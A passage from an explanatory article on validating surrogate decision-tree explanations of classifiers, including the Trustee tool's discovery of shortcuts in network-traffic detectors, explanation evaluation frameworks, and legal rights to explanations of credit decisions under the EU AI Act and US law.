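For B, this is (0.125 / 0.234) × 0.5 = 0.267, which is its true total index. The upper bound derived earlier is the same formula without the last factor, so a few more queries can replace the bound with an estimate.

A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the classifier on about 50 of 1,000 test cases. Redrawing each of 20 ignored inputs once for each disagreement takes 1,000 queries, while the full sampling procedure with N = 1,000 takes at least 22,000. If the classes are balanced and we know the disagreement rate, the standard error of each total index is at most about 0.014.

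If redrawing the inputs that the tree ignores never changes the classifier's decision, the tree probably has the inputs it needs but combines them wrongly, and a larger tree may help. If redrawing them does change the decision, the analyst should add the missing input to the explanation, even if it doesn't fit in the tree.

### Repeating the procedure

Another test is to regrow the tree from new queries, perhaps twenty times, and count how often each input appears. The analyst should also reorder the columns each time. Otherwise, software that breaks ties by taking the first column could choose D over A in every tree.

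With random column orders and real applicants, about half of the full loan trees would use A and half would use D, but none would use both, which shows that the two inputs are substitutes. B and C would appear in every tree, in varying order. An explanation shouldn't depend on an input that appears only occasionally. When an input appears every time, sampling error is unlikely to be the reason, but the classifier may still not use it.

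Comparing the trees' outputs is not enough, because a tree that tests A and one that tests D agree on every real applicant. Measures of stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, can also be faulty. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) examined two such measures. Both gave perfect scores to explanations taken directly from a decision tree, as they should. But when the explanations and predictions were replaced with random noise, neither measure detected the faulty explanations.

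Their experiment also illustrates a more general test, in which the analyst runs the whole procedure on a model whose rule they already know. For the lender, the analyst could write a rule, apply it to real applicants' data, and try to recover the rule from queries alone. The rule should be difficult in the ways the real classifier might be, with interactions, correlated inputs and a rare class. A rule that approves applicants with exactly one of A and B is a good choice, because CART may not split on either input.

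An explanation method that misses a dependence known to exist in a test classifier is not safe to use on a classifier whose dependences are unknown. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since the real classifier may be more complicated. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that such a benchmark can eliminate bad methods but can't detect a method that works on simple cases and fails on real ones.

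### Testing the explanation on the classifier itself

The most direct test is to take realistic cases, change an input that the explanation identifies as important, and see whether the classifier's decisions change as predicted. In *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021), researchers used an interpretable neural network to look for image patches that might mislead an opaque one trained on driving scenes. They then tried the patches on the opaque network and found that they significantly influenced its output.

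In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts in published classifiers of network traffic. They suspected that the classifiers owed their high scores to these shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the data that wouldn't hold on a real network. They built Trustee, a tool that extracts a surrogate tree from any classifier, to check.

With its suggested starting settings, Trustee draws 30% of the data, grows a tree on part of it to imitate the classifier, and tests the tree on the rest. It then adds the cases where the two disagreed back into the data, so they count for more in the next round. After 50 rounds, it takes the tree with the highest fidelity and keeps only the ten branches that cover the most cases. It repeats all of this ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others. Adding the disagreements made the largest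 trees about 20% smaller and raised their fidelity by 2–3%.

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published systems. These are the four they describe in most detail.

| Classifier | Surrogate tree | Fidelity | Main inputs in the tree | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that detects VPN traffic | 3 tests | 1.00 | Three bytes near the start of the data | Altering the three bytes had no effect |
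| Random forest that detects 13 kinds of attack | 899 nodes, cut to 3 branches | 0.99 | Size of the server's largest reply | The forest missed all 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks |
| nPrintML, which detects malicious traffic | 4 main branches | 0.99 | Bits of the "time to live" field | Average F1 score was 0.28 on campus traffic |
| Kitsune, which detects unusual traffic | 3 branches | 0.99, or 0.94 after pruning | Number of packets | Anomaly scores fell with the number of packets |

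One classifier had a published precision and recall of at least 99.9% at recognising VPNs, which are encrypted connections. It read 784 bytes from each session, but the surrogate matched its decisions on every test case using only bytes 43, 47 and 49. These bytes contain nothing specific to VPNs. In the training data, every ordinary session began with a type of header that about 90% of VPN sessions lacked, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes.

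The researchers then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to look like those in ordinary sessions. If the tree were right, the network would now have misclassified every VPN session, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered more of the data, to 0.86 for bytes 32 to 63, 0.73 for the first 64 bytes, and 0.40, about the level of random guessing, for the first 128.

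The network must have been using other bytes all along, because Jacobs and colleagues altered only the test data and didn't retrain it. They conclude instead that it found alternative shortcuts. The tree therefore had perfect fidelity but was wrong about which inputs the classifier needed. The three bytes may still have some influence. For example, if the network took a majority vote among several copies of the same fact, changing one copy would make no difference. The broader conclusion that the network relied on headers has more support, although scrambling 128 bytes also creates very unusual data, which could itself lower the score.

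In a Heartbleed attack, a server reveals the contents of its memory by sending a reply that is too long. The data contained very few of these attacks, only three in the test set, so the researchers balanced the classes and retrained the forest. The tree's first test was on the length of the server's longest reply. After they removed that input, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the data had never closed the connection.

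The researchers created 1,000 new attacks with replies of similar length but closed each connection promptly. The forest missed all of them, which confirms that it was unreliable. The result is also evidence against the tree as an explanation of the forest. If the new replies were long enough to pass the tree's first test, as seems likely, the tree would have classified every attack as Heartbleed. The forest must also have depended on something else, probably the timing.

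nPrintML classifies traffic as malicious or harmless using 4,480 inputs, most of which are single bits of a packet. The main branches of its tree used the "time to live" field, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so this field nearly separated the two.

The poor results on campus traffic are consistent with such a shortcut but don't prove it, because the campus network differed in many other ways. The tree did help explain one failure. It identified port scans, in which an attacker looks for ways into a computer, by the absence of a second packet, but most port scans on campus had a second packet. The researchers also removed the main inputs and retrained the model, which still achieved an F1 score of 0.990 using one packet field. This is evidence about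 the data rather than the original model, because the retrained model is a different classifier.

The evidence was clearest for the surrogate tree of Kitsune, which detects unusual network traffic. The tree mainly used the number of packets in two time windows, so the researchers spread out part of the attack traffic to reduce the number of packets per second. The anomaly scores fell as predicted, in some cases to the level of harmless traffic. However, the change probably affected many of Kitsune's 115 inputs, so it is stronger evidence that packet rate matters than that those two inputs do.

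In all four cases, the trees led the researchers to real weaknesses, even when the details in the trees were wrong. Jacobs and colleagues chose systems they could reproduce, so the results don't show how common such weaknesses are. They also stress that finding no shortcut doesn't make a classifier trustworthy.

Later studies using Trustee ran into similar limits. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) reports that trees extracted from four different models had identical top parts. The models may all have learned the same shortcut, or the trees may reflect the data more than any particular model. Collecting better data removed one shortcut and revealed another. After another round, no obvious shortcuts remained, though the researchers said they couldn't rule out hidden ones.

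*Using Explainable AI for Neural Network-Based Network Attack Detection* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a Trustee tree with SHAP on 100 harmless cases from the tree's largest harmless branch. The six inputs on that branch nearly always pushed the neural network's output towards "harmless", so the two methods didn't conflict. But in every case, at least five other inputs that the branch doesn't show did the same.

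### What evaluation frameworks recommend

There is no agreed standard for testing explanations. *Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that proposed or used measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. It also warns against judging an explanation by whether it seems reasonable. If an explanation looks strange, a person can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Experts found the VPN tree strange, and in that case both the explanation and the model were at fault.

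*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends four criteria for evaluating explanations of AI in medical devices. The criteria are whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly (consistency), match what experts consider relevant (plausibility), reflect the model's internal workings (fidelity, in a stricter sense than agreement between outputs), and help people do their jobs (usefulness). The paper proposes reporting the results on a card that also states the explanation method's purpose and known limitations.

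The evidence for this framework is a small demonstration. The researchers compared two kinds of heatmap for one model that detects breast lesions. They used 150 artificial X-rays, half of which contained a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the angle of the image, even though the model's accuracy remained stable. One kind of heatmap located the lesions much better than the other.

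The demonstration shows that the criteria can distinguish between explanations, but the researchers didn't test whether explanations with better scores lead to better medical decisions. Plausibility is a risky measure when the goal is to find out what a model does. If a model relies on a mark in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap will highlight the mark and score badly on plausibility.

### What the law requires

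Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system must explain its role and "the main elements of the decision taken". According to the trade body Leaseurope, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right can apply to borrowers.

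Exactly when borrowers can start to use this right is less clear. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the final text, from the Council of the EU (2026), delays the main rules for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The delay covers most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a lender might argue that the right has no effect until then.

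In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons.

A ranking of inputs for the whole model may help to describe a system's role, but it doesn't give the reasons for one decision. In the loan example, A ranks far above C, but an applicant who has only B is refused and would get the loan by acquiring either A or C. For this applicant, C matters as much as A. B can't be a reason for the refusal because they already have it.

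The lender could find these reasons by changing each missing fact in the application and querying the classifier again. For an applicant with none of the three facts, the lender would also have to try combinations. Changing one fact at a time would show only that A is enough, so the applicant wouldn't learn that B and C together would also get them the loan.
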